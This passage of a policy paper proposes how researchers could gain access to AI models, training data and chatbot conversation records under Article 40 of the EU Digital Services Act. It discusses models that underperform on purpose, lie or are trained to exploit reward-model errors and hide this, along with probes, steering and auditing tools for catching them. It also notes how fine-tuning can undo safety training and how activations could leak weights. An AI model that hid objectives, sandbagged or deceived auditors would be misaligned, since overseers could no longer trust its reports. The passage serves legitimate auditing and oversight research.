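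Those scores understate what fine-tuning achieved. A very small amount of training restored the full ability of both underperforming models, but it also improved some of the harmless ones, which caused false alarms. Fine-tuning was therefore better at measuring a model's ability than at proving that it had been underperforming. Two underperforming models, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B, are also too few to support general detection rates.

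Fine-tuning can also answer questions about misuse, such as how persuasive a political campaign could make a chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights could become substantially more persuasive after further training on conversations that had changed people's minds in an earlier experiment. The researchers did not modify the closed models they studied. A vetted researcher with fine-tuning access could try the same training on the model behind ChatGPT, and the result would be directly relevant to the DSA's concern with elections.

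"Fine-tuning access" covers several kinds of service. The simplest trains the model on examples of correct answers. More flexible services let researchers define what counts as an error, or use reinforcement learning to reward the model for good answers. Developers have good reason to control all of these, since any of them can undo safety training.

### Reading activations and gradients

To use activations, a researcher runs a set of texts through the model, records the activations and trains a probe to recognise something in them. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

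score = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_n·a_n + b.

A score above zero might mean "this answer is a lie" and a score below zero "this answer is honest".

Casper and colleagues give an example of evidence that activations can provide and answers cannot. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Prompting can reveal cases where it does, but cannot prove that it never does. If no probe could predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the user's politics make no difference. Even so, a probe may fail only because it is too weak.

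Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model was under instructions to deceive and otherwise answered the question correctly. The table gives the average chance that the probe ranked a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Labelled conversations | Text and output probabilities only | With one layer of activations |
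|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

So one layer of activations was worth more than thirty times as many conversations. Further layers added almost nothing, except in the Mistral model. But when the team tested its best-equipped probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Activations helped much less with these unfamiliar lies, which would worry an auditor most, than with the kind the researchers had prepared for.

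Gradients show which changes to an input would push the model towards a particular answer, so a researcher can search for failures systematically instead of by trial and error. This works very well for images, where a researcher can adjust a pixel slightly. The search is harder in language models because a word can only be replaced with another word, though several methods get around this.

### Altering the internals

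A probe can show that a model represents an applicant's gender, but not that gender affects its decision. To find out, the researcher has to change the representation and see whether the decision changes too.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) did this in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They first ran texts with stronger and weaker associations with gender through a model, to find the direction in which its activations differed. They then removed any explicit mention of gender from a test case, such as a loan application, and shifted its activations along that direction:

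h′ = h − ρ·u + λ·v.

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *u* is the gender direction with length 1, and *v* is the same direction scaled to suit the model. Subtracting ρ·*u* removes the existing gender signal, and λ, which runs from −1 to 1, sets how much to put back. If the model rates the applicant's credit differently as λ changes, its decision depends on gender.

The team simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. It repeatedly found substantial dependence on protected attributes where ordinary prompt tests had found little or none. It then confirmed the bias with a different kind of prompt test. This makes the finding more credible, but it also means a better-designed prompt test could have found the bias without access to the model's internals.

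Altering a model's internals can also mislead investigators. In AuditBench, shifting the models' activations in a direction meant to make them more honest reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### Holding the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can do all of the above without asking the developer each time. Casper and colleagues compare this with "de facto white-box" access, where researchers run whatever computations they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their list of auditing techniques, holding the weights adds only the ability to copy them.

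A researcher would then rarely need the weights if the interface were flexible enough, but such an interface would be hard to build. Chauvin's team made its 290 variants by fine-tuning models, deleting some of their weights and adding random noise to others, and collected 416 million outputs. Few developers would think to offer all of that as a service. Having the weights also lets a study continue if the developer retires the model, though requiring developers to keep old versions running would do the same with less risk of theft.

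Many universities lack the hardware to use the weights of a large model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, and one with a trillion weights needs two terabytes.

### Documents and training data

Training data can explain where a behaviour came from, which even complete access to the finished model may not. In the best-known test, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), the team wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such error was preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained a language model to exploit these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

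Four other teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model's internals and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective by finding the documents about the errors. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not discover it. Training data was clearly important, but it was unusually useful in this experiment because a small set of documents stated the model's strange preferences outright. The experiment also cannot show how well a team would have done with the internals alone.

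Training data also matters for questions about information and democracy. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 118 million articles from state-controlled media in web data of the kind developers use for training. These articles made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data. Nobody outside a company like OpenAI can tell how many such articles it kept for training, so outsiders can only guess at the effect on ChatGPT.

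A developer could publish the share of each language and type of source in its training data, or let researchers check whether a particular text is included, without handing over the whole dataset. Plain documentation also prevents mistakes. One author attributed a model's behaviour to a training method and learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model. Of all these items, documents are the closest to what Article 40 already covers, so an extension could include them with few changes to the existing system.

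### Is prompting enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that prompting a model is not enough to test it rigorously. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so testers have to guess which ones matter and will miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also cannot tell from prompting alone whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain its answers does not solve this, because its explanations often do not match how it arrived at them.

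White-box access helps with each of these problems, and an auditor who has it can still run every black-box test. Even attacks on closed models often start with white-box work, since researchers have developed attacks on open models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Google, however, told EU lawmakers drafting the AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

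A year earlier, Bucknall and Trager (2023) had reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* to find out what researchers need. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability relied on an API alone, but 5 of the 15 on evaluation did. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access largely decided which projects they took on. But prompting was enough for many evaluations at the time, as long as researchers could automate it.

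They proposed a "research API" for closed models, which would add five things to the ordinary commercial service:

- information about the model, its fine-tuning and its training data;
- output probabilities and control over how the software picks each token;
- stable versions that stay available after newer ones come out;
- fine-tuning, at least on examples of correct answers;
- "model families", meaning related models that differ only in size or in how much fine-tuning they have had.

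More sensitive access would go only to researchers who had earned more trust. The proposal is a good starting point for a drafter, though it leaves out much of what interpretability research needs and the evidence behind it is biased. The search for papers started with five AI companies and research groups, and 32 of the 66 papers studied a model that the researchers or their own organisation had built. The counts reflect what people did with the access they had, which may differ from what outsiders would do with more.

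### Later evidence for and against

Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, largely agree with Casper's team and try to apply the argument to the EU's Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so they suggest three levels. Prompting with minimal information might be appropriate for a minor update, probabilities and limited fine-tuning for a significant jump in ability, and full white-box access for a model whose release depends on the result. The proposal is useful but rests on existing literature and expert opinion rather than a new experiment.

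Later experiments have been less favourable to deep access. In AuditBench, the most successful tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did nearly as well. Those tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference or even did harm on the others. The investigator often neglected them, could not separate useful signals from noise, or found a clue and drew no conclusion from it.

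This does not refute Casper and colleagues, whose argument concerns what an auditor could do with full access. AuditBench tested a few existing methods with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the investigator, and a better investigator might have got more out of them. But it does show that access to activations is of little use without good ways to interpret them. Even the most successful tool could not have worked through an ordinary chat window, because it sent raw text without the usual user and assistant turns. A clause granting "black-box access" would have excluded this tool if it covered only the public chatbot.

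*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) found that, across 60 test cases on a small open model, internal evidence changed what the audit reports cited, but a citation did not guarantee that the evidence supported the finding. A regulator could easily mistake a report that cites internal evidence for a more rigorous one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least prompting, because prompting tests the system itself, works for any type of model and exposes less of the developer's property. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the developer gives auditors honest answers from the same system that everyone else uses.

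Goyal and colleagues (Cen is a co-author) simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries it had. Access to the raw scores and then to the hidden layers improved detection, because many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer.

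The value of deeper access therefore depends on the research question, so a clause should not fix one level of access for every project. Condition (e) of Article 40 already provides a suitable test, because it requires data to be necessary and proportionate. A researcher could justify each operation in the same way. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, as platforms must under Article 40(6), and these experiments help to judge whether it is good enough. Thousands of free queries would be a fair substitute for activations in a study of unequal error rates, but a poor one if the researcher suspects the developer of faking the answers.

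### How a model differs from platform data

Platform data records what happened to people, while a model is a tool that researchers can run, copy and change. The table compares the two, assuming that researchers write their own prompts and use a fixed version of the model.

| | Personal data | Danger if leaked | Computing power needed | Repeatability | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
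| Platform data | Nearly always | Users lose their privacy | Usually modest | Same records, but nobody can rerun the events | High |
| Answers and probabilities | Little | Usually low | The developer's, for every answer | High | Some, because rivals can train on answers |
| Activations and fine-tuning | Little | Moderate to high: may reveal the design or weaken safeguards | The developer's, and often a lot | High | High |
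| Weights | Some, where the model has memorised text | Very high and permanent | The researcher's own, in large amounts | Complete | Highest |
| Training data | A great deal | Loss of privacy and trade secrets | Large storage and search capacity | High, if the developer keeps it | High |

Two assumptions behind Article 40 fit models badly. The first is that data exists before a researcher requests it. Most evidence about a model is created only after the request, so a developer's catalogue would have to list model versions and permitted operations as well as records. The second is that users' privacy needs strong protection. Experiments on a model often put no user's privacy at risk, and the main dangers are misuse and copying of the model.

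A model is also useful for things other than research, whereas a history of what a platform recommended has little use except for study or abuse. Someone with free access to a powerful model could use it to write software, or use its answers to help train a competing model. An approval would therefore need limits on volume and purpose that a request for platform records does not need.

### Three research questions and the access they need

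A political scientist wants to know whether a chatbot gives the wrong polling hours more often in Turkish than in German. She needs to run automated prompts on a fixed version of the public product, with its web search and standing instructions switched on, since either could cause the errors. Detecting the difference of two percentage points in the earlier example would take about 7,600 answers, or $76 at one cent each. Activations would not help her measure the gap. If she later wants to explain it, she could first ask for the search logs and the standing instructions.

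To test whether a model could give more help with a cyberattack than its refusals suggest, a security researcher needs the version with the fewest safeguards. If that version does badly, the model may still have the ability, so the researcher also needs limited fine-tuning and a weaker model to train in the same way for comparison. Both models can run on the developer's servers. Giving the researcher the weights would add a great deal of danger without helping to answer the question.

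A computer scientist wants to know whether activations could be used to warn users that a chatbot is lying. She needs the activations from one layer near the output, for conversations she supplies. A hundred labelled conversations may be enough for a first test on one kind of lie, but she should include several kinds because the probes did badly on unfamiliar ones. Her approval should let her request more layers if the first gives poor results, as it might for a model like Mistral's. The developer could send compressed activations instead of the raw ones. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and compressed them to 256 numbers, and their probes still worked.

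## Access to conversation records and usage statistics

A researcher with a fixed version of a chatbot can measure how often it gets polling hours wrong, but she needs records of real conversations, or statistics based on them, to find out how many voters ask it about polling hours and whether they believe the answer. Conversation records resemble the data lawmakers had in mind in Article 40 more than anything else a developer holds, but they are much more private than most activity on a social network.

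### What test prompts cannot show

The number of people a chatbot misleads depends on three quantities:

people misled = people who ask × share of wrong answers × share who believe a wrong answer.

Test prompts can estimate the share of wrong answers but not the number of people misled. Suppose a chatbot gets polling hours wrong 10% of the time and half the people who get a wrong answer believe it. It would mislead 100,000 people if 2 million asked and 1,000 if 20,000 asked, but the test result would be the same.

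Developers also make their tests harder than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Real users also supply context that a tester would be unlikely to think of. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*. One of the two researchers read 400 conversations in which users mainly shared feelings or reflections, nearly all of which also contained a request. A Brazilian user pasted a Bible verse and asked what it meant, then described a religious role they were preparing for and an illness that made it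 hard to fulfil. A test set with separate questions on religion and health would miss this combination.

Dependence develops over many conversations, so a single prompt cannot test for it. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more, so heavy use may not be the cause. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need data on each person's chatbot use and well-being over time.

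Conversation records can also show how often a chatbot has the chance to influence people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 300 users. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This does not measure persuasion, because many of the suggestions were probably harmless, such as an offer to shorten a text. But a researcher with such records could pick out the suggestions about politics or medicine. Health was the most common topic in the study, at 10.1%.

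### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies conversations with its Claude models without having people read them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. An audit of a run on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups.

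Anthropic applied Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic, to a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. Anthropic also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics it knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, but only 84% in a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. The lower figure is more relevant to research on risks.

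Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because it only detects patterns across many conversations. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, this kind of search showed that most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. To study misuse, Anthropic therefore needs more detail than it publishes.

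A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), does give figures for rare harms. It estimates that Claude distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and the user's actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). Intervals this narrow imply a sample of more than a million conversations, which no outside group could have collected from Claude's users.

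The largest study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard colleague. It found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports that the sample contained about 1.1 million conversations and that models classified the messages, so no researcher read them. To study users' jobs and demographics, the team sent pre-approved queries to an outside vendor that held the data. The vendor returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

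OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 and excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex. The first release used 100,000 messages a month. It left out people who had opted out of model training, users under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. Each exclusion is defensible, but together they leave out minors, whom the DSA specifically aims to protect, and many of the people who misused the service. The first release broke down topics by US state, but its data files gave only a rank by messages per person for EU countries, which is little help for studying risks in the EU.

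Outsiders can check part of this work. OpenAI published the instructions it gives its classifiers and compared their labels with human judgments on public conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could therefore apply the same categories to their own data. But outsiders cannot draw a new sample from OpenAI's records, check it for classification errors or split up broad categories such as "Practical guidance", which includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice.

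This matters most for OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, from October 2025.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about a million people a week. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods. The two figures on suicide already use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Outside researchers cannot recalculate either figure using the other definition.

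### Donated and openly collected conversations

Researchers have found two ways to get conversations without the developer's help. One is to offer people a free chatbot if they agree to be recorded. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes WildChat, a public dataset that researchers collected this way between April 2023 and July 2025. It contains 4.7 million conversations, but Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its users had only one. Just 837 users had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so the dataset is poorly suited to studying dependence. People who know that strangers will read their messages may also avoid intimate subjects.

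The other way is to ask people to donate their own histories. Users can export their data from ChatGPT, and many do. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) records 1,633,986 requests for data access worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 534. The donation studies are much smaller. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) recruited 36 undergraduates at one American university through flyers and paid them $10 each. Karnam and colleagues recruited their 300 participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid $5 for the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Clickworker, a similar site.

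Donors differ from other users in ways that affect the results. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants did paid online tasks and many were students, which helps explain why work made up only 18.5% of conversations in their Indian sample, compared with 27% worldwide as reported by OpenAI. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their data leave out casual users. People who have confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may be especially unwilling to share those conversations for a few dollars. Even if none of them refused, OpenAI's figure of 0.15% implies that a sample of 1,252 donors would include only about two such people in a given week.

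Unlike the published totals, donated histories let researchers follow the same person over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared users' first three active months with their last three and found that the share of conversations in which they mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points. New users joining the service could not have caused that change. OpenAI separates messages from accounts before classifying the messages for its regular statistics, so those statistics cannot show whether individuals changed how they used the service.

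Researchers would still need data donations if developers had to share their records. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that researchers need independently collected data to verify what a company provides, and that on social media such data has proved more reliable and accurate than data from the companies' research interfaces.

### Why a conversation is more sensitive than a post

People usually expect others to read what they post on a social network, but not what they ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or a debt. Platforms hold private data too, but a list of recommended videos seldom reveals as much as what a person tells a chatbot about why they cannot sleep.

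Removing names from conversation records protects users only a little. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with users' names and email addresses, but they acknowledge that the conversations themselves might identify someone. A town, a job and a rare illness can together be enough to identify a person. Anthropic's definition of private information for Clio therefore includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

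Conversations also contain information about people who never used the chatbot. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and asked whether the age gap was acceptable. That user could agree to donate the conversation without the partner's consent. EU privacy law protects details about a person's health, religion or sex life more strictly than ordinary personal data.

Business secrets raise a similar problem. An employee who pastes a draft contract or source code into ChatGPT puts the employer's secrets in OpenAI's records. Article 40(5) does not require the "confidential information" a company may protect to be its own, so OpenAI could probably invoke the provision to protect its users' secrets. But the employer has no role in the procedure and might never learn of the request for data. Anthropic avoids the issue in its Clio research by excluding business customers,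 some of whom have agreements that bar Anthropic from retaining any of their data. As a result, the research does not show how people use, say, a health chatbot that an insurer has built on Claude.

Anthropic's safety staff can already read conversations that the company's systems have flagged. If users thought that university researchers might read their chats too, some would stop confiding in the chatbot. That could harm them, and it would make the records less useful for research.

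### How many conversations it takes to measure a rare harm

Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the same proportion as OpenAI estimates for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The number of conversations a researcher needs is approximately

n = 1.96² / (r² × p),

where *p* is the true rate, here 0.0001, and *r* is the error she will accept as a fraction of that rate. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence.

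| Aim | Conversations needed | Harmful ones expected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one | 30,000 | 3 |
| Estimate within 50% of the true rate | 154,000 | 15 |
| Estimate within 20% | 960,000 | 96 |
| Estimate within 10% | 3.8 million | 384 |

An estimate within 20% for each of the 27 member states would require about 26 million conversations. These figures are calculated for one conversation per user, because conversations from the same person tend to be similar. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's 202,590 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones, but these might all come from a few people.

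Processing the sample need not cost much. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81 in 2024 prices, or less than $500 for a million. Classification errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the raw count would be almost eleven times the true number. A researcher can correct for this only if she knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If she thought it was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, her corrected estimate would be about twice the true rate, however large the sample.

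Withholding counts for small groups also distorts the estimate. Suppose that of the 100 harmful conversations, 45 are in English, 20 in German, 12 in French and 23 in other languages, with fewer than ten in each. If the developer withholds every count below ten, the published counts add up to 77. Dividing this by a million gives a rate 23% too low.

Differences between languages may matter more than the total, which hides them. One of the small languages might have had five harmful conversations out of 5,000, ten times the average rate. That could mean the safety training works badly in that language, which a regulator would want to know. OpenAI's first release merged rare work activities into an "other" category. Merging the small languages in the same way would keep the overall rate correct but hide the problem.

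A clause should therefore state which number has to reach the minimum. Requiring at least 100 people to have suffered the harm would remove almost every breakdown in this example, while requiring at least 100 people to have used the language would let the developer report the five cases. The second option protects those five people less well, so the developer might have to round the count or add a little random noise.

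### From published totals to individual records

Published totals pose the least risk to users, and anyone can use them without vetting. OpenAI adds random noise to its statistics to provide "differential privacy" with ε = 2, which means that adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a very small chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee applies to individual messages rather than people, so it is weaker for someone who has sent hundreds of messages. OpenAI also rounds shares to three decimal places, so a harm that occurs once in 10,000 messages would appear as 0.000. The law could require finer figures, a breakdown by EU country and set categories of harm, but researchers would still be limited to questions that somebody had anticipated.

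When the developer runs queries for researchers, they can choose the question. A political scientist might ask how many users in Germany asked about voting procedures in the month before an election, and how many of the answers contained a false date. The developer would run a classifier and return the counts. She would not see the conversations, so she would need the classifier's instructions and its error rates on a hand-checked sample. She would also have to trust that the developer ran the query as written. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* proposes letting researchers' own code run next to the platform's data, with automatic checks on what leaves the system and signed records of each run. OpenMined makes software for this purpose, so it has an interest in the idea. The records would make tampering with the code easier to detect, but someone independent would still have to confirm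 that the data was complete.

In a secure room, physical or online, researchers can read conversations but take away only results that someone has checked. This would solve much of the classification problem. In the example above, a researcher could read all 1,090 flagged conversations, discard the false alarms and read a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier had missed. She could also follow users over time, identified by code numbers. She could not publish the conversations, and another team would need its own approval to check her interpretation of them. The users would not have agreed to this, so a coordinator should ask whether counts could answer the question before letting anyone read the text.

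Individual records shared with consent can offer the most detail about each person, because researchers can combine a complete history with a survey on, for instance, loneliness or voting. These records can still cause harm. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT or Gemini histories that people were paid to share through a data company, and the researchers still restricted access to secure systems and reported only aggregate results.

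This route does not give researchers a representative sample. A law could make the sample more representative by requiring the developer to invite randomly selected users on the researchers' behalf. The developer could also report how those who accepted differed from those who declined in age, country and amount of use. Users with the most sensitive conversations might still decline, but researchers would no longer depend on people who do paid tasks on Prolific or Clickworker.

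## Providing access securely and judging a developer's refusal

Researchers only need to read conversation records, so the records can stay in a secure room. Experimenting on a model requires the model itself, running on expensive hardware. Whoever controls that hardware can limit what researchers do with the model and what they take away, so how access is provided largely determines which refusals are reasonable.

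### Applying the grounds for refusal to a model

A platform that objects under Article 40 must argue that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, and it must offer an alternative. The first ground would seldom help a developer that runs its own model, because it has the weights and can compute activations for any text a researcher supplies. A clause that covered experiments would instead have to let a developer object that it cannot carry out the operation, for example because it has deleted the model version in question.

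The second ground covers stolen weights and exposed training methods, but it is poorly suited to misuse. If a researcher used a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, the developer's service would still be secure and no trade secret would have leaked. A developer that foresaw the danger would therefore struggle to object under the wording of Article 40(5). A drafter should add serious danger to other people as a ground for refusal.

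Neither ground for refusal covers cost. Exporting a table costs a platform little, but an experiment on a large model can occupy dozens of expensive chips, so the clause should state who pays and up to what amount.

### Why the computation should go to the model

Take an illustrative model with a trillion weights and 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 values per token. At 2 bytes per value, one token yields

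100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes,

or about 3.3 megabytes of activations. A million tokens, roughly 750,000 words of English, yield about 3.3 terabytes. The weights take up only 2 terabytes, so a researcher who downloaded all the activations would move more data than a thief who copied the whole model. The calculation even leaves out the further values that each layer computes internally.

Most studies need far less. The table shows what would leave the developer's servers if the million tokens made up 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each.

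| Data sent to the researcher | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 terabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 33 gigabytes |
| One layer, averaged over each answer | 164 megabytes |
| The same averages, compressed to 256 numbers per answer | 2.6 megabytes |
| One probe score per answer | 10 kilobytes |

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of remote access over a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. At that speed, the full set of activations would take 15 hours to download, while the probe scores would arrive almost at once. Downloads were also slow in a European pilot described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), where researchers sometimes waited up to 30 minutes for activations, although the pilot's largest model had only 70 billion weights.

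Sending less data also protects the weights. A layer multiplies a list of numbers *a* by a matrix of weights *W*:

y = W·a.

A researcher who reads both *a* and *y* for one token learns little about *W*. With 16,384 sufficiently different tokens, she could in principle solve the equations for every weight in the matrix. Rounding would introduce errors, but more tokens would reduce them. Casper and colleagues warn that this kind of information may allow reconstruction, but say a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk. A ban on copying weights would therefore achieve little without a limit on the other data that leaves the server.

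### A research interface

The simplest arrangement is an interface with a fixed list of operations. The developer gives the researcher a key tied to her approval. She submits her text and selects an operation, such as returning output probabilities, recording one layer's activations or fine-tuning. The server checks the request against the limits of her approval, runs it and returns the result. OpenAI has offered its customers fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through such an interface.

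The developer supplies the computing power. If customers already use the same operation, a researcher's request costs the developer no more than a customer's. New operations cost more because engineers have to build them. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* points out that an interface works well when many researchers ask similar questions, but a company would have to keep hiring engineers if every project needed something new.

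So an interface supports only the methods built into it. A researcher who could read activations but not change them could not repeat the experiment that shifted activations along a gender direction to test for bias. But an interface is enough for running large numbers of automated prompts, reading output probabilities and doing standard fine-tuning, and it is the easiest means of access to monitor.

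### Code that runs beside the model

OpenMined proposes a more flexible approach for platform data, in which researchers send their own code to the company's servers. In OpenMined's version for AI models, the developer's server holds both the real model or data and a mock version in the same format. The researcher downloads the mock version and uses it to write and test her code. She then submits the code to the owner for review. If the owner approves it, the server runs it on the real material and sends her only the answer.

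OpenMined has run pilots with Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit, among others. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes another demonstration, with the research group EleutherAI, in which outside evaluators queried a non-public training dataset. The method therefore suits training data and usage records as well as models.

The procedure is poorly suited to a legal right of access because the owner approves the code and can veto the research. Under a mandate, the developer could inspect the code for leaks, but a regulator would have to rule on its objections. The reviews also take time. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried out the procedure with GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of test data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test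 took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Only 71 seconds of that time went to transferring the material, computing and returning the results. At that rate, a researcher who revised her code 200 times would spend about 90 hours in such meetings.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, avoids most of this by restricting the form of the code. A researcher uses a programming library called NNsight to write an experiment, such as "read the values at layer 40, change three of them and continue". The library turns it into a list of operations, each attached to a point in the model's computation. The server carries out the list while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The changes are temporary, so many people can share one loaded copy of the model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, ran arbitrary code, so it needed a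 separate copy for each user.

NDIF hosts open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to set it up. A publicly funded computing cluster in Illinois supplies the chips. Researchers who have a US affiliation or an American collaborator can use them free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

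Researchers clearly need such a service. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on how models work internally. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a common knowledge test. The cost and difficulty of running large models may explain this, but secrecy cannot, since much better open models were available. In their tests, remote access was faster than loading a model locally for models with 3 billion or more weights.

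The European pilot used the same design at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Sixteen researchers from seven countries shared eight graphics chips (GPUs) for six weeks in 2025, and a model with 70 billion weights needed five of the eight. The service handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day, though some runs crashed or froze. All the participants wanted to keep their access, but few gave feedback, so their satisfaction ratings are weak evidence.

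Neither service hosts closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret, but a closed model would need stricter limits on what users can save. NDIF's users can work with a copy of the weights, which is harmless only because anyone can download them.

A cap on output would be a strong protection against theft of the model. At 10 megabytes a day, smuggling out the illustrative 2-terabyte model would take nearly 550 years. The cap would not protect a short secret, such as a page of standing instructions, so someone would still have to check the results.

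Running code beside the model suits most research on its internals, but not work that needs huge numbers of activations on the researcher's own machines. Some methods train a second, smaller model to break activations down into understandable parts. Users of the European pilot said it lacked built-in support for one such method. A developer that refused to release the activations would have to let researchers train these smaller models on its servers.

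### A secure enclave

When a researcher's code runs on a developer's servers, the developer can read her test questions, and she has to trust it to run the code unchanged. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can help with both problems.

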